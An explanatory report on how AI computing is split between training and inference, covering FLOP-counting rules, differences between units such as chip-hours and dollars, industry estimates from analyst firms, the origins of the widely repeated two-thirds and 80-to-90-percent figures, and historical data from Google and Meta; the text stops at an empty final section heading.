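# How AI compute divides between training and inference, and how the division is shifting

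## Training, inference and the units they are counted in

AI compute is the computing that specialized chips do for artificial intelligence. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its output. Inference runs a model to produce output, such as the answer to a user's question, without changing those numbers. Many AI chips can do either job, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between the two. The division affects the company's finances and the design of its data centers, and it matters for laws that set thresholds based on training compute.

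Published figures for the division often measure different things. Some count arithmetic operations, while others count chip-hours, dollars or watts. The word "training" sometimes covers everything a lab does except serve customers.

### What the chips do

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), of which Nvidia is the main supplier, or comparable designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They are good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in running a language model. The model consists of parameters, billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that encode patterns learned from text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word.

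Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model processes a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. This computation, from input to output, is called a forward pass. The training program then compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, works back through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly. It repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

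The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers refine it through further training on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from its scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of small models that learn chess, used a common version of reinforcement learning. The model wrote a group of attempts at each chess puzzle, and a checking program gave each attempt a reward. The algorithm subtracted the group's average from each reward, divided the result by the spread of the group's rewards, and changed the parameters to make better-than-average attempts more likely. Generating these attempts, known as rollouts, is inference, although it happens during training.

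Answering a request takes forward passes but no backward pass. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work into two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results for each one in a "KV cache". In the second, decode, the model produces its output one token at a time, with a separate forward pass for each token. Each pass reads from the cache and adds to it.

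### Two rules for counting operations

The usual unit for an amount of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximations that most later estimates use. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training, with repeats counted each time. Then:

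- training takes about 6ND FLOP in total;
- running the model takes about 2N FLOP per token.

The factor of 2 comes from the forward pass, which performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, or four operations per parameter, which brings the total for training to about six. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-3, explains that the backward pass computes how the error depends on both the parameters and the intermediate values, and that each of these calculations is about as large as the forward pass.

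N counts only *active* parameters, those used to process a given token. Many current models send each token through only a few of their internal blocks. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so running it takes about 64 billion FLOP per token. Training a model of that shape on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 32 billion × 10 trillion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full trillion parameters would overstate this by a factor of 31. Running a model takes a third as much compute per token as training it, so inference compute matches training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

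Researchers still use the two rules together. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) estimated the compute for its reinforcement learning runs as 2N per token for generation plus 6N per token for updates, counting both prompt and response tokens.

The rules' main omission is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The computation for attention grows with the length of the text, not with N. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention increases the 2N by a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). They dropped the term because they worked mostly with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The GPT-3 paper also dropped it, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total computation in the models it covered. For a model 8,000 numbers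 wide, the formula gives an increase of about 1% at 1,024 tokens. The increase is 26% at 25,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI assumes for a typical request from a coding agent, and at 128,000 tokens attention takes more computation than everything else combined. Newer designs can raise or lower these figures. For example, the method Kimi K2.6 uses to shrink its cache makes attention in decode take three to four times as many FLOP. Some recent work keeps the term. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, retains the factor of 6 but includes sequence length in the sum that it multiplies.

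Cached input, by contrast, makes a count of 2N per token too high. When a request begins with text that the system has already processed, as happens at nearly every step of a long coding session, the provider can reuse the stored results and skip most of the work. In one estimate, Epoch AI assumes 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, with 80% of the input billed at the cheaper rate for cached text. Only about 6,000 of these 26,000 tokens need a fresh forward pass, so counting 2N for all of them gives a total more than four times too high, before adding the compute that new tokens use to attend to cached ones. Estimates of inference compute that start from a provider's token totals have the same problem.

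### Four uses of a lab's compute

A lab's chips do four kinds of work, and "training versus inference" groups them differently from "R&D versus serving". In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list what happens before a named model appears: experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation (a model writing training text), tests of ideas, and the training of whole models that the company never releases. They count both pretraining and later refinement as part of the final training run.

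| Use of compute | Training or inference | R&D or serving |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | Training, apart from rollouts | R&D |
| Experiments and unreleased models | Mostly training | R&D |
| Inference for research, such as writing synthetic data and testing models | Inference | R&D |
| Answering users and customers | Inference | Serving |

Inference done for research counts as both inference and R&D, so a lab's R&D share can be larger than its training share. Suppose a lab uses 20% of its FLOP on final training runs, 40% on experiments, 15% on inference for research and 25% on serving customers. Leaving rollouts aside, its inference share is 40% and its serving share is 25%. A reader who took its 75% R&D share to be all training would overstate training by 15 percentage points.

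Staff use of a company's own models is hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes internal deployment, where a developer runs a system for its own purposes, from external deployment to customers or the public. When an engineer uses the company's model to write code, that use is internal inference, and it is also R&D if the code is for developing models. The company may well classify it differently in its accounts.

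### Why the share depends on the unit

Suppose everyone agrees on the categories. The inference share can still come out very differently in FLOP and in chip-hours, because chips never reach their rated speed and fall short of it by different amounts in different jobs. The measure of this is utilization. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization*, an explainer from a chip research firm, defines it as the operations a model logically requires, divided by the most the hardware could have performed in the same time. It links the two units:

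chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

For example, a lab might spend 10²⁴ FLOP each on training and inference, using chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 on 16-bit numbers. If training runs at 30% utilization, it takes about 0.93 million chip-hours. If inference runs at 10%, it takes about 2.78 million. Inference is therefore 50% of the lab's compute in FLOP and 75% in chip-hours. If a lab with the same utilizations split its chip-hours evenly, inference would account for only a quarter of its FLOP.

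Inference usually has lower utilization than training because, during decode, the chips must reread the model's parameters from memory at every step and do little arithmetic with each byte. Memory speed therefore limits how fast decode runs, and the arithmetic units are idle while data loads.

Actual utilization varies considerably. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites 40% to 70% for training frontier models. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, they give 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix, a discrepancy that suggests outsiders know little about the real figure. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open model, gives measured utilization of 21% in pretraining and well below 10% in the refinement stages, where the model generates text and the batches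 are small. Those stages took 1.7% as many chip-hours as pretraining but only about 0.65% as many FLOP. Real records therefore show a gap between chip-hours and FLOP, although this was a modest run on older chips and the refinement stages mixed generation with ordinary training.

The 10% figure does not hold for all inference. Prefill handles many tokens at once and keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, a provider can process many users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. *What is your GPU*, from the Belgian chip research institute imec, points out that this has a limit, because every user brings a separate cache, and with many users or long texts the reading of caches becomes the bottleneck. In Epoch AI's theoretical model of a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6, output rises until about 870 people are using it at once, when arithmetic becomes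 the constraint. A well-filled system could then run far above 10%, and if inference matched training's 30%, the lab in the example would be back to 50% in both chip-hours and FLOP. Denain and Wu note that failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs leave research chips less busy than those on a final training run, so R&D as a whole also looks larger in chip-hours than in FLOP.

A chip's rated speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it works with, and is higher for less precise ones. Denain and Wu use a rated speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. A job that runs at 30% of the first rating runs at about 20% of the second. To add up fleets of mixed chips, analysts often convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its rated 8-bit speed by that of an H100. This measures arithmetic capacity and can undervalue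 chips meant for inference. According to SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound*, a chip with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory can be better for interactive serving.

The split changes again when measured in dollars, because chips differ in price. On November 24, 2026, the cloud company Spheron listed Nvidia's H100 at $2.98 an hour and the H200, which has more and faster memory, at $4.80. If the lab in the example trained on H100s and ran inference on H200s at those prices, with the chip-hours unchanged, inference would account for 83% of its rental bill. If it swapped the chips, inference would account for 65%.

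Measuring in power has the same effect, since chips differ in how much they draw. Some figures in watts describe only the power a site can supply, so they can't show how its operator divides the chips. Figures for power consumption depend on the mix of hardware. If the example lab's inference chips drew half as much power as its training chips, their 75% of the chip-hours would account for 60% of the energy.

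## Estimates of the share for the whole industry

No one tracks what all the world's AI chips are used for, so every figure for the industry's inference share is an estimate. Analysts work from spending, counts of chips and their users, the number of tokens models process, or the types of hardware manufacturers ship. Most of their estimates for 2025 and 2026 fall between 45% and 67%, but these cover different parts of the industry. The best-known figure, that inference takes two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, is a prediction with very little evidence behind it.

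### Adding up what customers spend

Market research firms estimate how much customers pay for AI computing and divide the total between training and inference. Gartner (2025) estimated in October 2025 that customers worldwide would spend $18.3 billion that year on rented cloud infrastructure built for AI, including $9.2 billion (50%) on inference. For 2026, Gartner (2026) forecasts $23.3 billion for inference and $19 billion for training, an inference share of 55%.

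Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) covers managed AI platforms, services in which a provider operates the hardware and software for the customer. It estimates that training made up 73.9% of a $4.6 billion market in 2022 and that training and inference were level in 2024. For 2025, it puts managed inference at $23.1 billion and training at $16.3 billion, a split of 58.6% to 41.4%.

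Both firms count purchases, so they leave out the work that companies do on their own chips, such as when Google trains its Gemini models on its TPUs or Meta's systems choose which posts to show. The omission is large, judging by capital spending. *Aggressive Procurement of NVIDIA GB and Rubin Racks by North American CSPs* (2026), a release from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, puts the 2026 capital spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at more than $770 billion, about 18 times Gartner's total for the same year. The comparison is loose, because capital spending also pays for buildings and for equipment that lasts several years.

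Gartner's category can't include all the compute that AI labs rent. Gartner forecasts that the category will grow 96% in 2026, which implies a market of about $21.6 billion in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic alone reportedly spent $23.1 billion on cloud compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

### Counting chips and assigning them to users

Epoch AI starts by adding up the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and other makers have sold, converting them into H100-equivalents, and allowing for installation time. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to go into operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

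Working out who uses the chips is harder, because labs rent much of their hardware and rarely disclose how much they have. OpenAI, however, disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia had been selling, then divided the capacity by the power a server draws per chip to estimate 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. As a check, it converted OpenAI's reported cloud bill into chips at typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gave 384,000 and the spending method gave 506,000.

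Estimates for other labs require more guesswork. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69% were operating. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, including the compute that runs its models for customers. That gives DeepMind 46% of the operating fleet, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million. Meta's lab shares a fleet with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of the split "pretty rough".

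Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also gives estimates of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Together the five labs had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. This fits Epoch AI's earlier conclusion, from May 2026, that the five best-supplied labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If only 12 million were operating, the same total would be 51%, although slower installation would also reduce the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, to companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and to other kinds of AI such as recommendation, video generation and robotics.

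Figures from the labs cannot be used as estimates for the whole world. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers. If all five labs did the same, their serving would account for 19% of the world's AI compute and their R&D for another 19%, leaving 62% unknown. The world's serving share could then be anywhere from 19% to 81%. There is also little reason to expect the unknown part to follow the labs' pattern. A company that runs a downloaded model has no pretraining to do, while a new lab with few customers may use nearly all its chips for R&D.

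Counting chips therefore gives a fairly good total and a rough list of users, but estimating the inference share also requires knowing how each user splits its compute between training and inference. Counting chips also measures capacity, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

### Multiplying tokens by FLOP per token

An analyst can also start from the text that models process, multiply the number of tokens by the FLOP each one takes, and compare the result with what the world's chips can do. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of AI text, cites an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens a day worldwide in 2025. Suppose the average model took 64 billion FLOP per token, as Kimi K2.6 does. Taking the higher token count:

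- inference takes 10¹⁴ × 64 billion, or 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day;
- 16 million H100-equivalents, each rated at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day;
- at 10% utilization, inference would occupy about 2.3% of the chips.

The estimate is 0.23% with the lower token count and 23% with the higher count and a model ten times larger. Outsiders have little basis for choosing among these inputs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most compute-intensive models. Token totals are hard to compare because some providers count only output and others count everything a model processes. Google alone reported about 980 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025, more than three times the lower count for the whole world.

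Efficiency also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The same compute could therefore do about 77% more of this work than a year earlier, and an estimate that used the old efficiency would overstate the number of chips needed by the same percentage.

The low percentages above don't show that inference is a small part of AI compute, because they cover only language models. They omit recommendation systems, most image and video generation, and the chips that providers hold in reserve for busy periods. Token counts also cover only inference, so calculating its share requires a separate figure for training. *Photons = Tokens* assumes that training takes 30% to 40% of AI electricity. That would leave 60% to 70% for inference, but this split is an input to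 the paper's calculation and doesn't come from its token counts.

### Sorting hardware by intended use

In its May 2026 release, TrendForce expects high-end training servers to make up about 55% of the AI servers shipped in 2026. That leaves at most 45% for inference servers, which TrendForce expects to overtake training servers in the medium to long term. Servers are hard to classify this way because a buyer can use the same machine for either job. TrendForce notes that Nvidia markets this year's main systems, its GB and VR racks, for both.

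In the release, TrendForce also estimated how much computing power the five big cloud companies will gain by buying these racks, using 16-bit speed for training and 4-bit speed for inference. On that basis, training power will grow by 56% in 2026 and inference power by 122%, though both figures cover the same purchases. Inference power grows faster because of Nvidia's improvements to 4-bit speed, so the gap doesn't mean that cloud companies will give more of the racks to inference.

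Chip types are no better a guide to the split between training and inference. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) forecasts that GPUs will account for 69.7% of this year's AI server shipments and custom chips for 27.8%, but Google's TPUs, the leading custom chips, are used for both training and inference. The consulting firm Deloitte expects chips optimized for inference to bring in at least $50 billion in 2026, against $200 billion or more for general AI chips. Inference chips would then make up about a fifth of sales, but Deloitte expects inference to be two-thirds of compute that year, so most inference would run on the general chips.

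Shipment figures also cover only new machines, so a server from 2023 doesn't appear in the 2026 figures even if it is still running. Operators can move older hardware to inference when they buy faster machines for training. AI server shipments also leave out the ordinary servers that, according to TrendForce, cloud companies use for the computing and storage needed before and after a model runs.

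McKinsey classifies data-center capacity, which includes older machines. *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*, published in December 2025, gives 20.9 gigawatts for AI inference and 23.1 gigawatts for training worldwide in 2025, making inference 47.5% of the total. The article attributes these figures to McKinsey's own demand model, and McKinsey's *Data center demands* presents the same 44-gigawatt total as part of a "continued momentum" scenario. The 47.5% is therefore a modeled estimate of demand, even though 2025 was nearly over when the article was published. McKinsey counts search and recommendation engines as inference, along with chatbots.

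### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

Deloitte's estimate is the one most repeated by other writers. In late 2025 it predicted that inference would account for roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. The only endnote to that sentence cites the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid*, an opinion article from January 3, 2025, by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of the chip company SambaNova.

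Liang wrote that training had outweighed inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023. Liang described "an emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal in 2025, and predicted that inference would be ahead "by an ever-widening margin" in 2026. The article gives no data or sources for these claims.

So none of the three numbers is a measurement. The one-third figure for 2023 is an unsupported statement about the past, and the one-half figure for 2025 was a forecast made in the first week of that year. The two-thirds figure isn't in Liang's article; Deloitte added it without explaining how it was derived. Deloitte also changed what the numbers refer to, from Liang's "workloads", which could mean jobs, chip-hours or something else, to "compute".

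The original article warrants caution for other reasons too. It gives New York City's electricity use as 55 terawatt-hours a year and, in the same sentence, as about 10,000 gigawatt-hours a day. The second figure is 66 times the first. Liang also had a commercial interest in the subject, since Deloitte lists SambaNova among the makers of inference-optimized chips.

A year later, the prediction was being repeated as fact. In *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, Knight (2026) quoted Cameron McCaskill, head of sales at the inference-chip company Positron AI, as saying that about two-thirds of AI workloads were now inference. McCaskill put the 2023 share at 15%, less than half of Liang's figure. If both accounts came from measurements, they would probably not agree about 2026 and differ so much about 2023. The two-thirds figure may still turn out to be about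 right, but widespread repetition is not evidence for it.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it counts | Year | Inference share | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | "All compute", unit not given | 2025 | 50% | Forecast, from Liang |
| Deloitte | "All compute", unit not given | 2026 | About 67% | Forecast |
| McKinsey | Gigawatts of data-center demand for AI | 2025 | 47.5% | Modeled estimate |
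| Futurum Group | Dollars spent on managed AI platforms | 2025 | 58.6% | Estimate |
| Gartner | Dollars spent on rented AI cloud infrastructure | 2025 | 50% | Estimate |
| Gartner | Dollars spent on rented AI cloud infrastructure | 2026 | 55% | Forecast |
| TrendForce | AI servers shipped | 2026 | At most 45% | Forecast |

All of these estimates could be correct at once. A cloud company might have 1,000 old servers, 800 of which do inference, and buy 1,000 new ones, using 550 for training and 450 for inference. Inference would then account for 45% of the year's shipments but 62.5% of all the company's servers. If each new server is three times as fast as an old one, inference would account for 54% of the company's rated computing power. If each new server draws twice as much electricity, inference would account for 57% of the electricity drawn. Counting only the servers the company rents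 to customers could give yet another share, depending on whether the company trains its own models on the servers it keeps.

The figures from TrendForce and Futurum are compatible because training can take most of the new servers while customers of managed platforms spend most of their money on inference. This is especially plausible if the largest training runs use chips that developers own or rent directly.

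Definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement, and some of these firms are probably wrong about the industry. The *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook*, from the property services firm JLL, agrees with McKinsey that training was ahead in 2025, but puts AI at only about a quarter of data-center workloads that year, while McKinsey's model puts it at 53% of data-center demand. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI data-center capacity at 29.6 gigawatts, about a third less than McKinsey's 44. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) covers AI work in the cloud, as Gartner does, but puts training ahead until 2033, whereas Gartner puts inference ahead already. ABI measures capacity and Gartner measures dollars, but that difference seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

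### The range the evidence supports

Inference seems to have taken between 40% and 60% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and its share seems to be somewhat higher in 2026. The lower end allows for JLL's view that training still drove most of the demand, and the upper end is close to Futurum's figure. Deloitte's estimate of two-thirds for 2026 is possible but has the weakest support of the estimates in the table. Claims of 80% to 90% date from before chatbots.

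This range summarizes analysts' judgments and has no statistical margin of error. The true share could lie outside it, particularly if the large companies use their own chips differently than their customers do. The evidence for the direction of change is stronger. Gartner and Futurum both show inference gaining share, and the firms that still estimate a larger share for training expect inference to overtake it.

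A narrower estimate would need information from the companies that own the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In one of the few disclosures of how these companies use their compute, Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that figure does not separate training from inference.

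## Inference at Google and Meta, before chatbots and now

Google and Meta have both published rough figures for how their AI computing was divided between training and inference before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Inference accounted for about 60% of machine-learning energy at Google and 70% of AI power capacity at Meta. Most of this inference was ranking search results, choosing posts and advertisements, translating text and recognizing speech.

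### The first TPU

Google discussed special chips for its data centers as early as 2006. It decided against them because the few programs that could benefit ran almost for free on spare capacity, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). Google changed its mind in 2013, when it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, running the neural networks that recognized their speech would require doubling its data centers.

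Google designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months. The chip was for inference, and Google aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training. The TPU multiplied 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference, while virtually all training at the time used numbers with a fractional part.

The projection covered a single product and had no counterpart for training, so it can't be used to calculate inference's share of compute. But it shows that Google expected inference to cost enough to justify a dedicated chip. Jouppi and colleagues list six small models that represented 95% of the TPUs' work, each with between 5 million and 100 million parameters. One was RankBrain, which helps rank search results, and another was part of Google's translation system.

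### What the two companies reported

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, measured the energy Google used for machine learning during one week each April from 2019 to 2021. They included all of the company's TPUs and GPUs, along with the attached servers and network equipment, and could tell training jobs from inference jobs. For inference that ran on CPUs, they used Google's profiling records to find how much CPU time went to inference software, then converted that time into energy using power sensor readings.

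In all three years, inference used about three-fifths of the energy and training two-fifths. The figures cover research, development and testing as well as live products, so the training share includes experiments. Machine learning used 10% to 15% of Google's total energy in those weeks. Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours in 2020, so if the April week was typical, inference used roughly 0.9 to 1.4 terawatt-hours that year.

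Inference's true share of energy was probably a little below 60%. Patterson and colleagues note that they may have counted some CPUs twice, and that programs unrelated to machine learning use some of the same software. Both errors inflate the energy attributed to inference. The share of FLOP would probably be lower still, because nearly all the CPU work was inference and CPUs do much less arithmetic per unit of energy than TPUs.

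*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) divides Meta's AI power capacity, the electricity its AI equipment could draw, into roughly 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference. The paper also estimates carbon emissions for six of Meta's production models from measured energy use, and inference accounts for a smaller share of those emissions. For five recommendation models, training and inference produced about equal emissions. For the sixth, a translation model, inference produced 65% of emissions.

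These six models accounted for most of the compute Meta used for inference, so it is odd that none of them reaches the 70% figure for the whole fleet. The difference in units may explain part of the gap. A company has to build enough inference capacity for its busiest hours, but the equipment draws less than full power when it is less busy, so inference would make up a larger share of capacity than of energy.

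The inference share also depends on whether the total includes data processing. In one of the recommendation models, data processing took 31% of the energy, experimentation and training 29%, and inference 40%. Without data processing, inference accounts for 58% of the remaining energy.

### Why running the models cost more than training them

Small models take little compute to train or to run. By the 6ND and 2N rules, a model of any size must process three times as many examples in use as in training before its inference compute overtakes its training compute.

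Take a ranking model with 20 million parameters that Google trains on 10 billion examples and then uses for 10 billion predictions a day. (The parameter count matches one of the models on the first TPUs; the other numbers are invented.)

- Training takes 6 × 20 million × 10 billion, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a little over an hour's work for one H100 at 30% utilization.
- A day of predictions takes 2 × 20 million × 10 billion, or 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

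Inference catches up with training after three days. If Google keeps the model for a month, inference accounts for 91% of the total.

Meta's prediction volume was large enough for this to happen quickly. Wu and colleagues report trillions of predictions a day across its data centers, more than double the number three years earlier. Its training runs were also short. The median run for a production model took 2.96 GPU-days, or about three days on one GPU, and 99% of runs took no more than 125 GPU-days.

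Frequent retraining increases training's share of compute. If Google retrained the example model every day on another 10 billion examples, inference would account for only 25% of the FLOP. Meta retrained the models behind its search service every hour and its translation models every week, and it updated some recommendation models continuously as new data arrived. Repeating a training run of median size every hour would keep about 71 GPUs busy all the time. Frequent retraining probably helps explain why training and inference had equal shares for the recommendation models, despite the enormous number of predictions.

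### The 80% to 90% claim

Many articles put inference at 80% to 90% of AI compute or energy, well above what either Google or Meta reported. The figure comes from statements about cost that accompanied the launch of inference hardware.

In March 2019, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced servers built around an Nvidia chip for inference. AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019) quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calling inference "the big market" at the company's conference that week, and included an estimate that inference accounted for 80% to 90% of the cost of machine learning at scale. When the servers went on general sale in September, Amazon (2019) said inference accounted for "up to 90%" of operational costs, "according to customers". That December, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update*, which announced the launch of servers with Amazon's own inference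 chip, gave the same figure and again attributed it to customers. A year later, an AWS spokesperson told AIwire (2020) that customers spent up to nine dollars on inference for every dollar on training.

Those statements may have been accurate for some customers. A business that trains a small fraud-detection model once and runs it around the clock could easily spend 90% of its budget on inference. But "up to 90%" is the upper end of what customers reported. Amazon gave no average and did not say how many customers it had asked or how they had calculated their costs.

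*Great Power, Great Responsibility* (McDonald, Li and colleagues, 2022), a study of ways to save energy when training and running language models, cited the AWS post and the 2019 AIwire article for the statement that inference accounts for "80% or more of AI computational demand". Amazon had given an upper limit on inference's share of cost, whereas the paper gave a lower limit on its share of computation.

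The United Nations University recently applied the range to energy. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) puts inference at 80% to 90% of total AI energy use in both its key points and its executive summary, but gives no source or method in either place. *UN Scientists*, a summary from the UN's regional information center (UNRIC), presented the range as one of the report's findings.

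The published range can be partly checked against other numbers in the executive summary. Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.42 watt-hours each, or about 383 gigawatt-hours a year, and that training GPT-4 took 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours. For one year of prompts and one training run, inference's share would be 85% to 88%, close to the published range. But this leaves out experiments and unreleased models, which Denain and Wu found take most of a lab's R&D compute. If the final run used a quarter of OpenAI's R&D energy, and all the rest also went to training, inference's share would fall to between 58% and 66%.

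ChatGPT is also a poor basis for a worldwide estimate of inference energy. Aczel and colleagues attribute about 20% of the 448 terawatt-hours data centers used in 2025 to AI. If 80% to 90% of AI's share went to inference, that would be 72 to 81 terawatt-hours, and their estimate for ChatGPT's text prompts would be only about 0.5% of it. Google's measurements are older, but they come from a known set of machines and a described method, so they are better evidence about energy than the 80% to 90% range.

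### How Google and Meta divide their chips now

Both companies have since built large labs for language models, and these labs compete with the older services for chips. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Meta Superintelligence Labs accounted for 52% of Meta's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 33% to 81%. The remaining 48% or so, about 830,000 H100-equivalents on the central estimate, went mostly to recommending posts and advertisements.

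The evidence for an even split is thin. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommendation, rather than to generative AI. But capital spending also pays for things other than AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of the spending goes to AI and 51% to the core business, leaving only 30% of the AI spending for recommendation. The other evidence comes from industry analysts, some of whom estimated in passing on a podcast that recommendation uses 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.

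At Google, the statement that Cloud gets about half of the machine-learning compute came from Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of its parent company, Alphabet, and described plans for 2025. For 2026, the company expects the share to be "just over half". It is unclear whether this means power, dollars or computing capacity. Epoch AI's guesses about how much of each half Google DeepMind uses imply this division at the end of 2025:

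| Part of Google's operating AI compute | Share | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, within Google Cloud | 18% | Running Gemini for business customers |
| Rest of Google Cloud | 32% | Chips rented to other companies; running other developers' models |
| DeepMind, outside Google Cloud | 28% | R&D; running Gemini for consumers, including in Search |
| Other internal uses | 22% | Advertising, recommendation, translation, maps and other services |

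DeepMind's total is 46%, with a 90% range of 32% to 67%. Only the first row is nearly all inference. Companies that rent Google's chips can use them for training or inference, and one of those customers, Anthropic, does both.

Epoch AI also estimates that DeepMind used about 1 million H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025, which would be 29% of Google's operating fleet. It bases this on an Alphabet expense category that consists mostly of shared AI research and development, which it considers weak evidence. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes roughly 40% of Google's compute. The SemiAnalysis estimate is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because it would leave only about 10% for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else outside Cloud.

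### How far the pattern applies to language models

The same arithmetic applies to a deployed language model, but each request takes far more computation than in the older services. A 20-million-parameter ranking model takes about 40 million FLOP per prediction. A model like Kimi K2.6 takes 64 billion FLOP per token, so writing a 1,000-token answer takes 1.6 million times as much computation as one prediction.

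The inference shares that Google and Meta reported are a poor guide to the share at a language-model lab, because language models take far more compute to train. Training GPT-3 took 405 GPU-years in 2020, according to Patterson and colleagues. At Meta, 99% of production training runs took 125 GPU-days or less each. GPT-3 took nearly 1,200 times that limit, though the GPUs may not have been the same. Labs have trained much larger models since then. A lab that starts a bigger run every few months can keep its inference share low even while its products gain users quickly.

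Language models also need retraining less often than recommendation models, which raises inference's share of compute. Recommendation models go stale as people's interests and the available posts change, so a company has to keep retraining them for as long as it uses them. A language model can answer questions for months without further training, and doubling its users doesn't double the training it needs. If a lab stopped developing new models, inference's share of its compute would rise toward 100%, whereas Meta would still have to retrain its recommendation models.

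The older services are changing too. According to Epoch AI, Meta now uses large recommendation models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and trains them on thousands of GPUs. Even before chatbots, Meta's training capacity rose 2.9-fold in 18 months, Wu and colleagues report, while its inference capacity rose 2.5-fold, apparently over the same period or a longer one. The 70% share for inference may therefore no longer hold even for the half of Meta's fleet that does the same kind of work as before.

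## What the accounts of OpenAI, Anthropic and others show

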